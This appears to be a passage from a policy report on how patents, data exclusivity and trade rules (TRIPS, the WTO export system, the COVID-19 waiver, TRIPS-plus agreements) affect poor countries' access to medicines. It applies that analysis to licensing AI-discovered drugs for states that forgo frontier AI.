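Combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996 and cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year. *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) reports that AIDS deaths in those countries fell by 84 per cent within four years. Few patients in Africa could get the drugs. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 a year.

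South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make cheaper medicines easier to obtain. The next year its pharmaceutical manufacturers' association and a group of mostly multinational companies sued, claiming that it breached TRIPS and the country's constitution. The case drew protests around the world, and the plaintiffs dropped it in April 2001. That autumn, after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. It later withdrew the threat, but Weber and Mills argue that the episode undermined its moral authority to demand concessions from countries facing a far larger epidemic.

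On 14 November 2001, trade ministers in Doha adopted the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001). They agreed that each member may decide on what grounds to grant compulsory licences and what counts as a national emergency, which can include HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Each member may also decide whether to allow parallel imports, which are genuine products that the owner has sold more cheaply in another country. The ministers also gave LDCs the first version of their exemption for medicines, which then ran until 2016.

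Syam, Munoz and colleagues (2021), in *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health on its Twentieth Anniversary*, see the declaration's main contribution as reaffirming what TRIPS already allowed. But the declaration also gave health ministries an agreed text to cite when a company told them that a licence was illegal. It left the home-market rule in place, though the ministers acknowledged that a country without drug factories could do little with a compulsory licence and asked for a solution by the end of 2002.

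### The export system and Rwanda

WTO members agreed on a solution on 30 August 2003, and it became Article 31bis of TRIPS in January 2017. It lets a government license production entirely for export. The importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it can't make enough of the medicine itself. The exporting government then licenses a manufacturer to make exactly that amount. The manufacturer must label the product distinctively and publish the quantities online before shipping. These rules are meant to stop anyone from diverting the medicine to richer markets. The patent owner receives a royalty in the exporting country, based on the medicine's value to the importing one.

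Rwanda is the only country to have received a medicine this way. Canada passed a law to use the system in May 2004, and MSF asked the Canadian generic company Apotex to combine three HIV drugs in a tablet taken twice a day. The combination was not on the law's list of eligible medicines, so the Canadian cabinet had to add it. Canada's health regulator approved the tablet in mid-2006, but for a year no government would notify the WTO that it wanted the drug. Governments told MSF they feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. The Clinton Foundation eventually put Apotex in touch with Rwanda.

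The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (2010) published Canada's official chronology of what followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for voluntary licences |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada grants a compulsory licence for that quantity |
| October 2007 | Rwanda opens a public tender |
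| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships 7,628,000 tablets |

The two shipments came to about 92 per cent of the authorised amount, which would have treated some 21,000 people for a year. *Delivery past due* (Elliott 2008) reports that Apotex bid 19.5 cents a tablet, or a little over $140 per patient a year. The cheapest generic price then on public record was $176. Apotex could bid this low because it charged only for the ingredients.

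Canada told other WTO members that the system had worked. It said the whole effort took three and a half years, including just over two months for the licensing procedure. The remaining time was spent on developing the drug, waiting for a country to request it, and Rwanda's tender.

Apotex and the campaigners thought the rules explained why so few countries asked. A government had to identify itself before anyone could guarantee it the drug, which gave companies and other governments time to talk it out of the purchase. Apotex had to name its customer before it could get a licence, but health ministries normally choose suppliers by open tender, so a manufacturer could complete the procedure and then lose the bid. Canada also limited each licence to two years, and a manufacturer had to repeat the procedure for any further order, even of the same drug for a neighbouring country. Apotex (2008)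 called the regime "too complex" and said it would not use it again unless Canada changed the law. Weber and Mills doubt that a company with shareholders would have tried to use it at all.

Rwanda also needed the system less than the story suggests. MSF pointed out that the country was already importing generic HIV drugs (Cronin, 2007). Indian companies could make many of these freely because India had no product patents on them. They could not freely copy a drug patented in India in 2027, so poorer countries may need the export system more in future than they did in 2007.

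In 2021 Bolivia tried to use the WTO system for importing medicines made under compulsory licence. It told the WTO it wanted 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, which Biolyse, a small Canadian company, hoped to make. Canada did not add the vaccine to its list of medicines that could be exported under such licences, and Biolyse never obtained one. In February 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, described the system as "practically unused".

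Some of the states that would give up the most by forgoing frontier AI have declared that they would not import under the system. They include Norway, Switzerland, Japan, Canada and the members of the European Union. The United Arab Emirates said that it would do so only in an emergency. The system also covers only medicines, their active ingredients and the diagnostic kits needed to use them, so a country could not use it to import an AI-designed battery.

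### Licences in use and what they saved

According to Weber and Mills, fewer than twelve countries had licensed a medicine for their own patients by the end of 2008. In 2018 Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer and the Medicines Patent Pool's first director, and three colleagues found 176 occasions between 2001 and 2016 on which 89 countries had used, or considered using, the exceptions in TRIPS to obtain medicines. Of these, 100 involved compulsory licences, including those for government use, and another 40 involved LDCs relying on their exemption. Governments went through with 152 of the 176. Many attracted little notice because a ministry had simply authorised a supplier in writing to deliver generics. But 137 of the 176 concerned HIV and related diseases, where patients had organised and Indian generics were available, so the count doesn't show that governments would act as readily over a cancer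 drug.

Brazil's licence on the HIV drug efavirenz shows what a government can save when such generics exist. In 2007 Brazil was paying the American company Merck $1.59 for each daily tablet. Merck offered to cut the price to $1.11, but Brazil knew that Thailand was paying about 65 cents. Brazil granted a compulsory licence in May and bought generics from India at about 45 cents, saving about $416 per patient a year. It also wanted a state laboratory to make the drug, but the laboratory could not supply it until 2009, so until then the savings depended on Indian factories that needed no licence.

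Colombia granted its first compulsory licence in April 2024, for the HIV drug dolutegravir. The patent holder, ViiV Healthcare, had licensed the drug through the Medicines Patent Pool but left Colombia out of that licence's main territory. ViiV's version cost the country about $1,200 per patient a year, while generics cost about $44 through the Pan American Health Organization's joint purchasing fund. Colombia's health ministry calculated that the money spent treating one patient with ViiV's version could treat 27 with generics.

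In both cases, other companies were already making the drug for other countries. If Brazil licensed the tuberculosis molecule soon after its approval, no generic would exist yet, and a manufacturer might need three years to develop and register one. Until then, a compulsory licence would help little except as a bargaining tool. Brazil won several price cuts on HIV drugs by threatening to license them. In 2017, while Malaysia was preparing a compulsory licence on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, the patent holder, Gilead, added Malaysia to its voluntary licence.

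### Retaliation

The United States publishes an annual review of other countries' intellectual property rules and puts the countries it considers worst on a Priority Watch List, which can lead to trade sanctions. Thailand joined the list in 2007 after issuing compulsory licences for several medicines, including two HIV drugs, and stayed on it in 2008 after licensing three cancer drugs. Abbott, the American maker of one of the HIV drugs, refused to launch several newer medicines in Thailand, which hurt patients who had no part in the dispute. But Abbott cut the price of the HIV drug to $1,000 a year for Thailand and some 40 other countries, so the licence may have helped patients in those countries too.

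Pressure can deter a government from issuing a compulsory licence. In 2016 Colombia was considering one for Novartis's leukaemia drug imatinib. According to leaked letters from its embassy in Washington, a US Senate aide warned that the licence could endanger American funding for Colombia's peace process. Colombia cut the drug's price by decree instead. Such warnings do not always succeed, as Colombia went on to license dolutegravir in 2024.

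WTO rules forbid members to punish a supposed breach of TRIPS without first going through the WTO's dispute procedure. They don't stop a government from cutting voluntary aid, or a company from keeping a new drug out of a market. A developer state could therefore offer something valuable, at almost no cost to its budget, by promising not to retaliate when a forgoing state licenses an AI-discovered product. The promise would have to list the actions it ruled out, because a forgoing state could seldom prove that a lapsed trade concession or a smaller aid budget was retaliation. It would not bind companies, which could still refuse to launch their products in the forgoing state.

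### The COVID-19 waiver

On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend much of TRIPS for anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. They argued that compulsory licences work one product and one country at a time, while a vaccine may depend on trade secrets and on many patents with different owners. The Rwandan case suggested that the export system would be too slow. Supporters added that governments had paid for much of the research and that rich countries had reserved most of the early doses.

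The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed the plan, as did the drug industry. They argued that shortages of factories, raw materials and trained staff limited production more than patents did, and that companies were already licensing capable manufacturers, as AstraZeneca had done with the Serum Institute of India. They also feared that suspending patents would discourage investment in the next pandemic.

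The United States had also opposed the waiver, but in May 2021 it supported one for vaccines only. The European Union instead proposed simpler rules for compulsory licences. WTO ministers adopted a compromise on 17 June 2022, more than 20 months after the original proposal.

| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Patents, trade secrets and other undisclosed information, industrial designs, copyright | Patents |
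| Products | Anything for preventing, containing or treating COVID-19 | Vaccines, with their ingredients and processes |
| Who may use it | All WTO members | Developing countries, with those able to make vaccines encouraged to opt out |
| Effect | Members need not grant or enforce the rights | A government may license a patent under relaxed conditions and must still pay the owner |
| Duration | Until most of the world was immune | Five years |

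The decision's main change was to let manufacturers export any share of their output to other eligible countries. Article 31 already allowed most of the rest, including licensing without prior negotiation in an emergency.

No government notified the WTO of a licence under the decision in its first two years. By June 2022 the supply of vaccine doses exceeded demand, and the Serum Institute had stopped making its AstraZeneca vaccine the previous December for lack of orders. The WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) describes a meeting that November at which some members called the decision too narrow and too late, and one blamed bureaucratic burdens for its limited use. Others credited strong intellectual property protection with the speed at which companies had developed vaccines. The decision is due to expire in June 2027.

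Opponents of the waiver were probably right that patents were not the main obstacle for the newest vaccines. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market. The full waiver might not have changed this, because suspending trade secret protection would have made it legal to use Moderna's secrets but would not have obliged the company to reveal them.

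Their argument was weaker for treatments, because generic makers can usually work out how to produce a pill. Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, through the Medicines Patent Pool for 95 countries, but left out Brazil, Argentina and Thailand. In those countries, a waiver could have let companies make or import a cheaper version.

The ministers had given themselves six months to decide whether to extend the waiver to tests and treatments. Developing countries pressed for the extension. Switzerland and others saw no evidence that patents were limiting supply, and the United States asked its trade commission to study the question before it took a position. The commission reported in October 2023 without recommending either course, and in February 2024 WTO members conceded that they could not agree. The waiver therefore covered only vaccines, although permission to use patents probably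 mattered more for pills. Many AI-designed drugs will also be pills, so states that forgo frontier AI should not expect WTO members to agree on a waiver for those drugs after a crisis has begun.

### Complaints when nobody has broken a rule

In a non-violation complaint, a WTO member argues that another member's lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from the agreement. Most WTO disputes instead allege that a member broke a rule. Non-violation complaints were designed for tariffs. For example, a country might lower its tariff on imported cheese, as promised, and then cancel the benefit to foreign producers by subsidising its own cheesemakers.

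If non-violation complaints applied to TRIPS, Brazil could follow every step of Article 31 and still face a case, because the United States might argue that its companies had expected 20 years of exclusive sales. TRIPS ruled these complaints out for its first five years, and from 2001 ministers repeatedly renewed a moratorium on them. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March 2026 without renewing it. *WTO's MC14 concludes without declaration as countries 'ran out of time'* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the conference sent the matter back to Geneva.

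Members disagree on whether the lapse made the complaints available. The United States and Switzerland have long held that they would become available as soon as the moratorium ended. The South Centre (2026) argues that they remain unavailable until ministers agree by consensus on how they would work, which ministers have never done. Most members share that view, including the European Union and Japan. D. Ravi Kanth, a trade journalist, reports that Bangladesh, Colombia and India defended it against the United States and Switzerland at a meeting in April. If a member filed a complaint, a WTO panel would have to settle the question.

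A flood of cases is unlikely. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) doubts that one is coming, and Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute* counts only 45 requests for consultations citing TRIPS since 1996. A government that lost could stall the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020. It would also only have to seek a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", not withdraw its measure.

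The South Centre worries more about the threat of a case than about the ruling. A health ministry with few trade lawyers might abandon a licence if a larger country mentioned a complaint, or accept stricter patent rules in a trade deal to avoid one. Article 31bis expressly bars non-violation complaints against licences under the export system, but an ordinary licence for a country's own patients, like Colombia's on dolutegravir, has no such protection.

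An AI agreement could have every signatory promise not to bring these complaints over AI-discovered products. A promise from developer states alone would not be enough, because Switzerland, home to Novartis and Roche, would be entitled to benefits as a forgoing state but could still file a complaint against Brazil.

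## Data exclusivity and stricter trade agreements

A factory with a patent licence, voluntary or compulsory, still needs a regulator to approve its version of a medicine. In many countries, data exclusivity blocks this approval for years, whether or not the medicine is patented. During that period, the regulator may not rely on the originator's trial data to approve a generic.

### How exclusivity blocks a generic

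Suppose a drug company tests the tuberculosis molecule on 3,000 patients and a regulator approves it. Instead of repeating those trials, a generic maker gives its own tablet and the original to perhaps 30 healthy volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood and how quickly. If the results match closely, the regulator concludes that the copy will work as well as the original.

That conclusion rests on the originator's trials, because a study of 30 healthy people can't show that a drug cures tuberculosis. The regulator therefore isn't allowed to draw it during the exclusivity period. The generic maker could run its own trials on thousands of patients, but then it would struggle to sell the drug cheaply. It would also have to give some patients an older treatment that doctors already knew to be worse, and an ethics committee would probably refuse to allow that.

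Data exclusivity starts automatically when the regulator approves the drug. No examiner checks whether the drug was new or obvious, so a rival can't get the protection revoked on those grounds. A compulsory licence overrides the patent but leaves the exclusivity in place unless national law provides otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission grant compulsory licences in a crisis, acknowledges that data protection could prevent their effective use.

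Data exclusivity is narrower than a patent in one respect. It restricts only approval in the country that grants it, so it doesn't stop a factory there from making tablets for export.

### What TRIPS requires

Article 39.3 of TRIPS applies when a government requires unpublished test data before approving a medicine or farm chemical that contains a new chemical entity. If producing the data took considerable effort, the government must protect them against "unfair commercial use" and, in most circumstances, against disclosure. The article does not specify how long this protection must last.

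Governments have disagreed about whether Article 39.3 requires data exclusivity. According to Buick (2019), the negotiators rejected an explicit exclusivity requirement and left "unfair commercial use" undefined. The United States nevertheless argued in a WTO case against Argentina that governments had to grant exclusivity. WIPO records that the two countries settled in 2002 without resolving the point, and that a World Health Organization commission later took the opposite view. The commission read Article 39.3 as forbidding dishonest practices but not stopping a regulator from relying on data it already holds. The negotiating history favours that reading. Least developed countries don't have to apply the article to medicines while their exemption lasts.

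Exclusivity has spread anyway, through national laws and trade agreements. The table gives the periods for a new medicine made by chemical synthesis.

| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| TRIPS Article 39.3 | None fixed |
| US law | 5 years |
| EU law, for applications before the 2028 change | 8 years, then 2 or 3 before a generic can go on sale |
| EU law, for later applications | 8 years, then 1 to 3, with a further year for holders of a special voucher |
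| United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) | At least 5 years |
| UK–Switzerland agreement of 2026 | At least 8 years, then 2 |

American law grants biologics, such as antibodies, 12 years of exclusivity. The first Trump administration tried to write a 10-year term into the USMCA, but Democrats in Congress had the clause removed, according to Citeline's *Biologic Exclusivity Provision In USMCA Is Boon To Generics Industry*.

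### Other TRIPS-plus terms

Lawyers call obligations stricter than those in TRIPS "TRIPS-plus". Besides exclusivity, American and European trade agreements often require governments to extend a patent to make up for time lost waiting for approval. Many American agreements also require linkage, under which a regulator may not approve a generic while the originator claims a patent on the drug. Regulators aren't equipped to judge patents, so a weak patent can delay a generic until a court rules. Some agreements, including those the United States signed with Jordan, Singapore and Australia, limit the reasons for which a government may grant a compulsory licence.

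A well-drafted patent licence can cover any patent extension, and the patent holder can deal with patent linkage by telling the regulator that it consents to the generic, but neither step affects data exclusivity.

Trade agreements can also make exclusivity end later in a poorer country than in a rich one. The Central America Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA) requires at least five years of exclusivity from the date of approval in the country concerned, and allows a company up to five years after its American approval to apply there. If American regulators approved a drug in 2028, exclusivity in the United States would end in 2033. A company that waited until 2033 to register the drug in Guatemala could keep generics out until 2038.

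### Jordan, Guatemala and Colombia

Jordan introduced five years of data exclusivity around the time it joined the WTO in 2000 and signed a trade agreement with the United States. Oxfam's 2007 report *All Costs, No Benefits* examined 103 medicines launched there since 2001 that had no patent in force. At least 79 per cent had no generic competitor, which Oxfam attributed to exclusivity. Oxfam estimated the extra cost to Jordan at $6.3 million to $22 million from 2002 to mid-2006. New medicines for diabetes and heart disease cost two to six times as much as in Egypt, which had no such rules.

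Looking only at unpatented medicines was a good way to separate the effect of exclusivity from that of patents. But some of the 103 medicines might not have attracted a generic maker even without exclusivity, because Jordan is a small market. Egypt also controls medicine prices tightly, so the comparison probably overstates the effect.

Shaffer and Brenner (2009), in *The Central America Free Trade Agreement*, found that the agreement's rules had removed some generics from the market in Guatemala and delayed others, and that some drugs would face generic competition in the United States before Guatemala. *Comments Concerning Special 301 Review* (2010), a submission to the US government by their organisation, CPATH, gives the example of the heart drug Plavix, which received retroactive protection that took a generic off the shelves. Colorlines' *The War Over Drugs in Central America and Washington*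 reports that brand-name drugs could cost up to 850 per cent more than a local generic.

The 850 per cent is a maximum, so we can't infer from it what Guatemalans paid on average. Plavix also had a patent, so it is a poor test of exclusivity alone. Researchers who extended the work with a survey and market analysis concluded that people perceived a larger impact than the evidence supported. Every purchaser who replied had noticed an effect of patents, but only 17 of the 29 people surveyed replied.

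Doctors Without Borders' *Testimony of MSF on IP Provisions in DR-CAFTA* describes how Guatemala's government alternated from 2003 to 2005 between bills that guaranteed data exclusivity and amendments that preserved some public health protection, under what MSF called extreme American pressure. Generic makers deciding whether to enter the market in those years couldn't know which rules would apply.

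Colombia adopted exclusivity by decree in 2002, ten years before its trade agreement with the United States took effect. Ifarma, a Colombian foundation that campaigns for access to medicines, estimated in 2012 that the decree had cost the country an extra $396 million between 2003 and 2011, or about $44 million a year. The estimate depends on when generics would otherwise have arrived and how far they would have cut prices, and nobody could observe either.

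Studies of trade agreements as a whole often find little effect on medicine prices. Palmedo (2021) gives two reasons to expect this even if the rules do harm. Stricter terms take effect only once a government writes them into national law, and they often make no difference until a drug's patent expires, many years after the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Long Fight Over Trade and Medicines* adds that total sales figures can hide large effects on particular drugs, and that the main commercial dataset combines six Central American countries into one.

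Exclusivity almost certainly kept some generics out of these three markets. Its cost is much less certain, partly because campaigners produced most of the estimates. None of these countries is a good guide to how exclusivity affects an unpatented drug that many generic makers want to copy, which is the case that matters most for AI.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted the largest revision of EU medicines law since 2004. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) explains that generic makers still can't refer to the originator's studies for eight years after approval. For a further period, regulators may process a generic but nobody may sell it, and the reform cuts this period from two years to one. A company can earn a year back, for example by meeting an unmet medical need, and another by proving an important new use, so the maximum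 protection remains eleven years. A voucher for developing an antibiotic against resistant bacteria can add a twelfth year, for that drug or another.

The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it will not apply until 2028, as El Español's *La reforma farmacéutica europea echa a andar este 23 de diciembre* (2026) reports. A&O Shearman's *Getting Ready For The EU Pharma Package* notes that drugs whose makers apply before then keep the old periods.

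Recent American trade deals push countries towards data exclusivity. Argentina has never accepted that TRIPS requires exclusivity, but its 2026 agreement with the United States obliges the country to report on the feasibility of introducing the USMCA's rules, which give five years of exclusivity to medicines and ten to farm chemicals. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, says the agreement also requires Argentina to repeal guidelines that restrict which patents its office grants. The reporting requirement does not commit Argentina to any new law, but it shows what Washington wants next. If Argentina gave up frontier AI in return for patent licences and then adopted exclusivity under a trade deal, it would lose much of the benefit of those licences.

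Taiwan agreed to treat US FDA approval as sufficient for sale, according to Thomson Reuters' *US-Taiwan Reciprocal Trade Agreement Signed*. This could bring new drugs to Taiwanese patients sooner, but it won't help a generic that the FDA can't yet approve.

Washington's bargaining power in these deals came partly from tariffs that it set country by country. In February 2026 it moved to a uniform 10 per cent tariff under a law that doesn't allow rates to vary by country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*. That weakened the threat of tariffs, although the United States can put pressure on trading partners in other ways.

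The trade agreement between Britain and Switzerland sets minimum periods of exclusivity. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports in *The UK-Switzerland FTA and the Internationalisation of Pharmaceutical Exclusivity* that these also cover veterinary medicines and pesticides, with ten years for ordinary pesticides and thirteen for low-risk ones. Barrie (2026) notes in *UK commits to pharma IP protection in Swiss trade deal* that the agreement stops either government from shortening its protection but lets both lengthen it.

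### Why AI could make exclusivity more important

The company that ran the trials receives data exclusivity, regardless of who or what invented the drug. If a court invalidated a patent because an AI system had conceived the molecule, the company would still have five years without generics in the United States and nine to eleven in the EU. Exclusivity could then be the drug's main remaining legal protection.

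Companies might then ask for longer periods, on the grounds that five years is too short to recoup the cost of a large trial. Medicines Law & Policy points out that the industry has justified stronger protection for decades by the rising cost of developing drugs, so protection ought to shrink if AI makes development cheaper. The legal scholar Peter Drahos has described intellectual property as a ratchet, which moves in only one direction, and the UK–Swiss agreement works that way. The industry can reasonably reply that AI may make discovery cheap while trials stay expensive, and that exclusivity protects the trials.

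Faster development would make exclusivity less important for drugs with sound patents. If a company filed a patent in 2027 and won approval in 2031, the patent would outlast even eleven years of EU exclusivity by five years. But once a forgoing state has a licence on that patent, exclusivity is the remaining barrier.

Suppose European regulators approve an AI-designed Alzheimer's drug in 2035, and the developer state has secured Norway a licence on every patent. Norway follows EU medicines law as a member of the European Economic Area. A Norwegian company could start production at once, but it couldn't apply for approval until 2043 or sell the drug until 2044. A patent filed in 2027 would expire in 2047 without an extension, so the licence would bring competition forward by three years instead of twelve. If the originator earned both extra years, competition would start only one year earlier.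 If nobody had been able to patent the drug, the licence would make no difference to when competition began.

### What a licensing promise would have to add

A promise that dealt with this problem would need terms like these:

1. The company that holds the trial data allows the regulator in every forgoing state to rely on them when it assesses a licensed manufacturer's version. This applies from the day any regulator first approves the medicine, whether or not anybody holds a patent.
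2. If the company has not applied for approval in a forgoing state, it authorises a regulator that has its file to share it, in confidence, with that state's regulator.
3. The company gives the same permission to regulators in other countries, so that a manufacturer there can get approval for export.
4. These permissions cover later doses, uses and formulations, and bind anyone who buys the rights to the drug.
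5. No signatory will treat reliance on the data as a breach of another trade agreement.

The first term waives data exclusivity, which helps Norway because its regulator can already consult the originator's file. Malawi, as a least developed country, needs no waiver for now, but its regulator may have no file to consult because the company may never apply there. The next term therefore gives Malawi's regulator a right of reference, which is permission to use a file that the company submitted elsewhere.

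A licence may set a deadline for export approval, as the nilotinib licence does, and American exclusivity can prevent the FDA from even accepting an application in time. The company that holds the exclusivity can waive it, as ViiV did for the HIV drug dolutegravir so that the Indian company Aurobindo could apply. The FDA tentatively approved Aurobindo's generic in 2016, three years after it approved ViiV's own product.

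Governments can also suspend exclusivity by law. The European Union's 2025 regulation calls for medicines law to do this for a manufacturer with a compulsory licence in a public health emergency. The suspension would last only as long as the licence and apply only to that manufacturer, and exclusivity would then resume without an extension. An AI agreement could use the same design without requiring an emergency. But France can't suspend EU rules alone, and Switzerland has promised Britain not to shorten its exclusivity periods, so the last term is necessary.

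A developer state can't simply hand over its companies' data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets in test data are property. The government may owe compensation if it uses the data after promising confidentiality, but not if the company knew about the intended use when it submitted the data. A developer state would therefore do best to change its approval rules to allow such sharing before companies submit their trial data.

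A forgoing state could also pay to rely on the company's trial data. American pesticide law lets a competitor rely on older data if it offers the originator a share of the cost, and an arbitrator sets the amount if they can't agree. If the trials of the Alzheimer's drug cost $300 million and forgoing states made up 5 per cent of the world market, their share would be $15 million. The company would want much more, because the years of exclusive sales it would give up in countries like Norway are worth far more than those countries' share of the trial costs.

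## Whether patents are what keeps medicines from poor countries

Waiving patents and data exclusivity helps patients only if those rights are keeping a medicine from them. Aid groups, economists and drug companies have argued about whether they do since the late 1990s, mostly over HIV drugs. Their evidence gives some idea of what a promise of licences would be worth to different states.

### Patents on HIV drugs in Africa

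In October 2001, a month before trade ministers met in Doha, Amir Attaran of Harvard and Lee Gillespie-White of the International Intellectual Property Institute published a survey of patents on 15 HIV drugs in Africa's 53 countries. Companies held 172 of a possible 795 patents (one for each drug in each country), or 21.6 per cent, according to *Intellectual Property and Health in Developing Countries*. The Harvard Gazette (2001) reports that more than half of the drugs had patents in three countries or fewer, and that few people received treatment anywhere, whether or not the drugs were patented there. Attaran and Gillespie-White concluded that patents had generally not been the obstacle to treatment and called for more foreign aid.

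The American drug industry's trade association called Africa a "patent desert". Treatment Action Group's *Nongovernmental Organization Access Effort Dealt Stealth Blow By Ivy League Development Institute* notes that Merck, which sold HIV drugs, gave Gillespie-White's institute $25,000 when the manuscript was completed. The grant is a reason to check the conclusion carefully, but the aid groups that objected did not dispute the patent count and used it in their own arguments.

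Five of these groups, including MSF and Oxfam, replied that the average was misleading because it didn't show which patents mattered. MSF's *Patents do matter in Africa, according to NGOs* reports that companies had patented the most popular combination, AZT with 3TC, in 37 of the 53 countries, and nevirapine, the only affordable drug of its class, in 25. Many of the unpatented drugs had inconvenient dietary restrictions or side effects that clinics had to monitor. In South Africa, which had 4.7 million people with HIV and half of the continent's pharmaceutical market, 13 of the 15 drugs were patented.

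The average also understates the problem because HIV treatment combines three drugs, and a patent on any one of them can block a combined tablet. If patents had covered 21.6 per cent of the possible cases at random, a given set of three drugs would have included at least one patented drug about 52 per cent of the time. Doctors could have chosen unpatented combinations, but companies tended to patent the most useful drugs most widely.

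The lack of a correlation between patents and treatment is weaker evidence than it seems. Hardly anyone in Africa was receiving treatment in 2001, so the figures could not have shown much higher treatment rates in countries without patents.

Attaran's argument about money was stronger. Manufacturing Chemist's *Failing the AIDS test* compares Cipla's price of $350 a year with a median African health budget of about $10 per person. A government with that budget couldn't treat many people at any price then on offer. But when donors pay, the price determines how many people they can treat. MSF put generic treatment at as little as $30 a month and the patented drugs at three times as much. A donor with $36 million a year could therefore treat 100,000 people with generics, or about 33,000 with the patented drugs. Aid and cheaper drugs each make the other more effective, so Africa's need for more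 aid did not show that patents were harmless.

### Patents on essential medicines

In a study published in 2004, Attaran extended his argument to other diseases by examining patents in 65 poorer countries on the medicines in WHO's 2003 model list of essential medicines. Many governments use this list to decide what to buy. WIPO summarises his result as 300 of 319 medicines probably off patent, with the rest patented in only some of the countries. Patents covered about 1.4 per cent of the combinations of medicine and country. Beall and Attaran, in *Patent-based Analysis of the World Health Organization's 2013 Model List*, found that 20 of 375 medicines were probably still under patent in some developing countries. Only seven of these had a patent on the active compound itself.

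Critics replied that the list was a biased sample, because a patent that made a drug expensive could also keep it off the list. Until 2002 WHO treated affordability as a condition for listing. It then decided that drugs should be made affordable after they were listed, and added a full range of HIV drugs. Attaran used lists from after this change, so the objection only partly applies to his results. WHO has since added many expensive drugs, including the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in 2015 and the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide in 2025, so a count of the current list would probably find more patents.

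Counting medicines also gives each the same weight, so an HIV drug that millions of people need counts no more than calamine lotion, which is also on the list. If 5 per cent of the medicines are patented, a lack of them could still cause much more than 5 per cent of the deaths that treatment could prevent.

The counts also cover only patents in the countries where patients live. MSF estimated that 80 per cent of the AIDS medicines it distributed came from India, according to Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*. Now that India patents medicines, an Indian patent can stop most such exports even if the company has no patent in Malawi, and a survey of Malawi's patents would miss this obstacle. 't Hoen (2003), in *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents, and Access to Essential Medicines*, saw the WTO's failure to settle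 the export question as a sign that the optimism after Doha had been premature.

### Prices after India began to patent medicines

India's switch to product patents in 2005 let economists study the effect of patents in a large, poor market that already had many generic makers.

Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, in *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, predicted the effect using monthly Indian prices and sales from 1999 and 2000. They studied four fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. Several of these drugs still had American patents, but Indian companies were selling their own versions. The economists estimated how buyers switched between products when prices changed, then simulated the market with the Indian versions of all four drugs removed.

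Without price controls, the foreign companies' prices would have risen by 100 to 400 per cent, and India would have lost about $450 million a year. If the government had held prices at their old level, the loss would have been $305 million, or about half of the country's spending on antibiotics of this broad type. Only $50 million of that $305 million would have been Indian companies' lost profits. Patients would have lost even at unchanged prices because many more pharmacies stocked the Indian brands. The foreign companies would have gained at most $53 million.

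The larger figures are very imprecise. The standard error on patients' losses without price controls was about 70 per cent of the estimate. But the model's prediction that ciprofloxacin would cost about five times as much without Indian competitors is roughly consistent with prices in Pakistan, where it cost about seven times the Indian price. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that foreign companies might have expanded their distribution or licensed Indian firms over time. If so, patients would have lost mainly from higher prices, and their loss would have equalled 24 per cent of antibiotic sales.

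These results favour a licence over a promised discount, because a discount leaves patients dependent on the company's own distribution network, while a licence lets local companies keep supplying the pharmacies they already reach.

Duggan and colleagues studied the effects of the change in India's patent law by matching Indian patents to the quarterly retail sales of about 1,000 drugs. The patent office granted its first drug patent in 2006, and companies could not easily predict when it would decide on the others. The economists could therefore compare how a drug's price changed after it was patented with how prices changed for drugs that were unpatented at the time.

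Prices rose by only about 3 per cent on average, but by about 20 per cent for drugs that a single company was selling when the system began. Drugs that received a patent had an average of 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 five years later. Sales volumes fell by about 27 per cent for a group of newer drugs that American regulators had approved between 1996 and 2004, though their sales had begun to fall before the patents arrived. Across the whole sample, any decline in sales volume was too small to measure reliably.

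Patents had so little effect partly because India had weakened them. A company that had invested in making a drug before 2005 could keep making it if it paid a reasonable royalty. Patent holders also had reason to fear price controls or a compulsory licence if they raised prices sharply.

The study is a poor guide to prices for AI-designed drugs, because every drug in it was on sale in India by early 2005, often from a dozen companies or more. A drug discovered in 2027 and patented in India would have no existing generic makers with a right to keep selling it. The price gap for a newer drug can be large. Natco sold the cancer drug sorafenib under India's compulsory licence at about a thirtieth of Bayer's price, though this is an extreme example, since India issued the licence because of the gap.

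### Whether patents bring medicines sooner

Patents can also help patients by giving a company a reason to sell its drug in a country. Registering a drug and telling doctors about it costs money, and a company that expects competitors to enter the market immediately may not launch it there.

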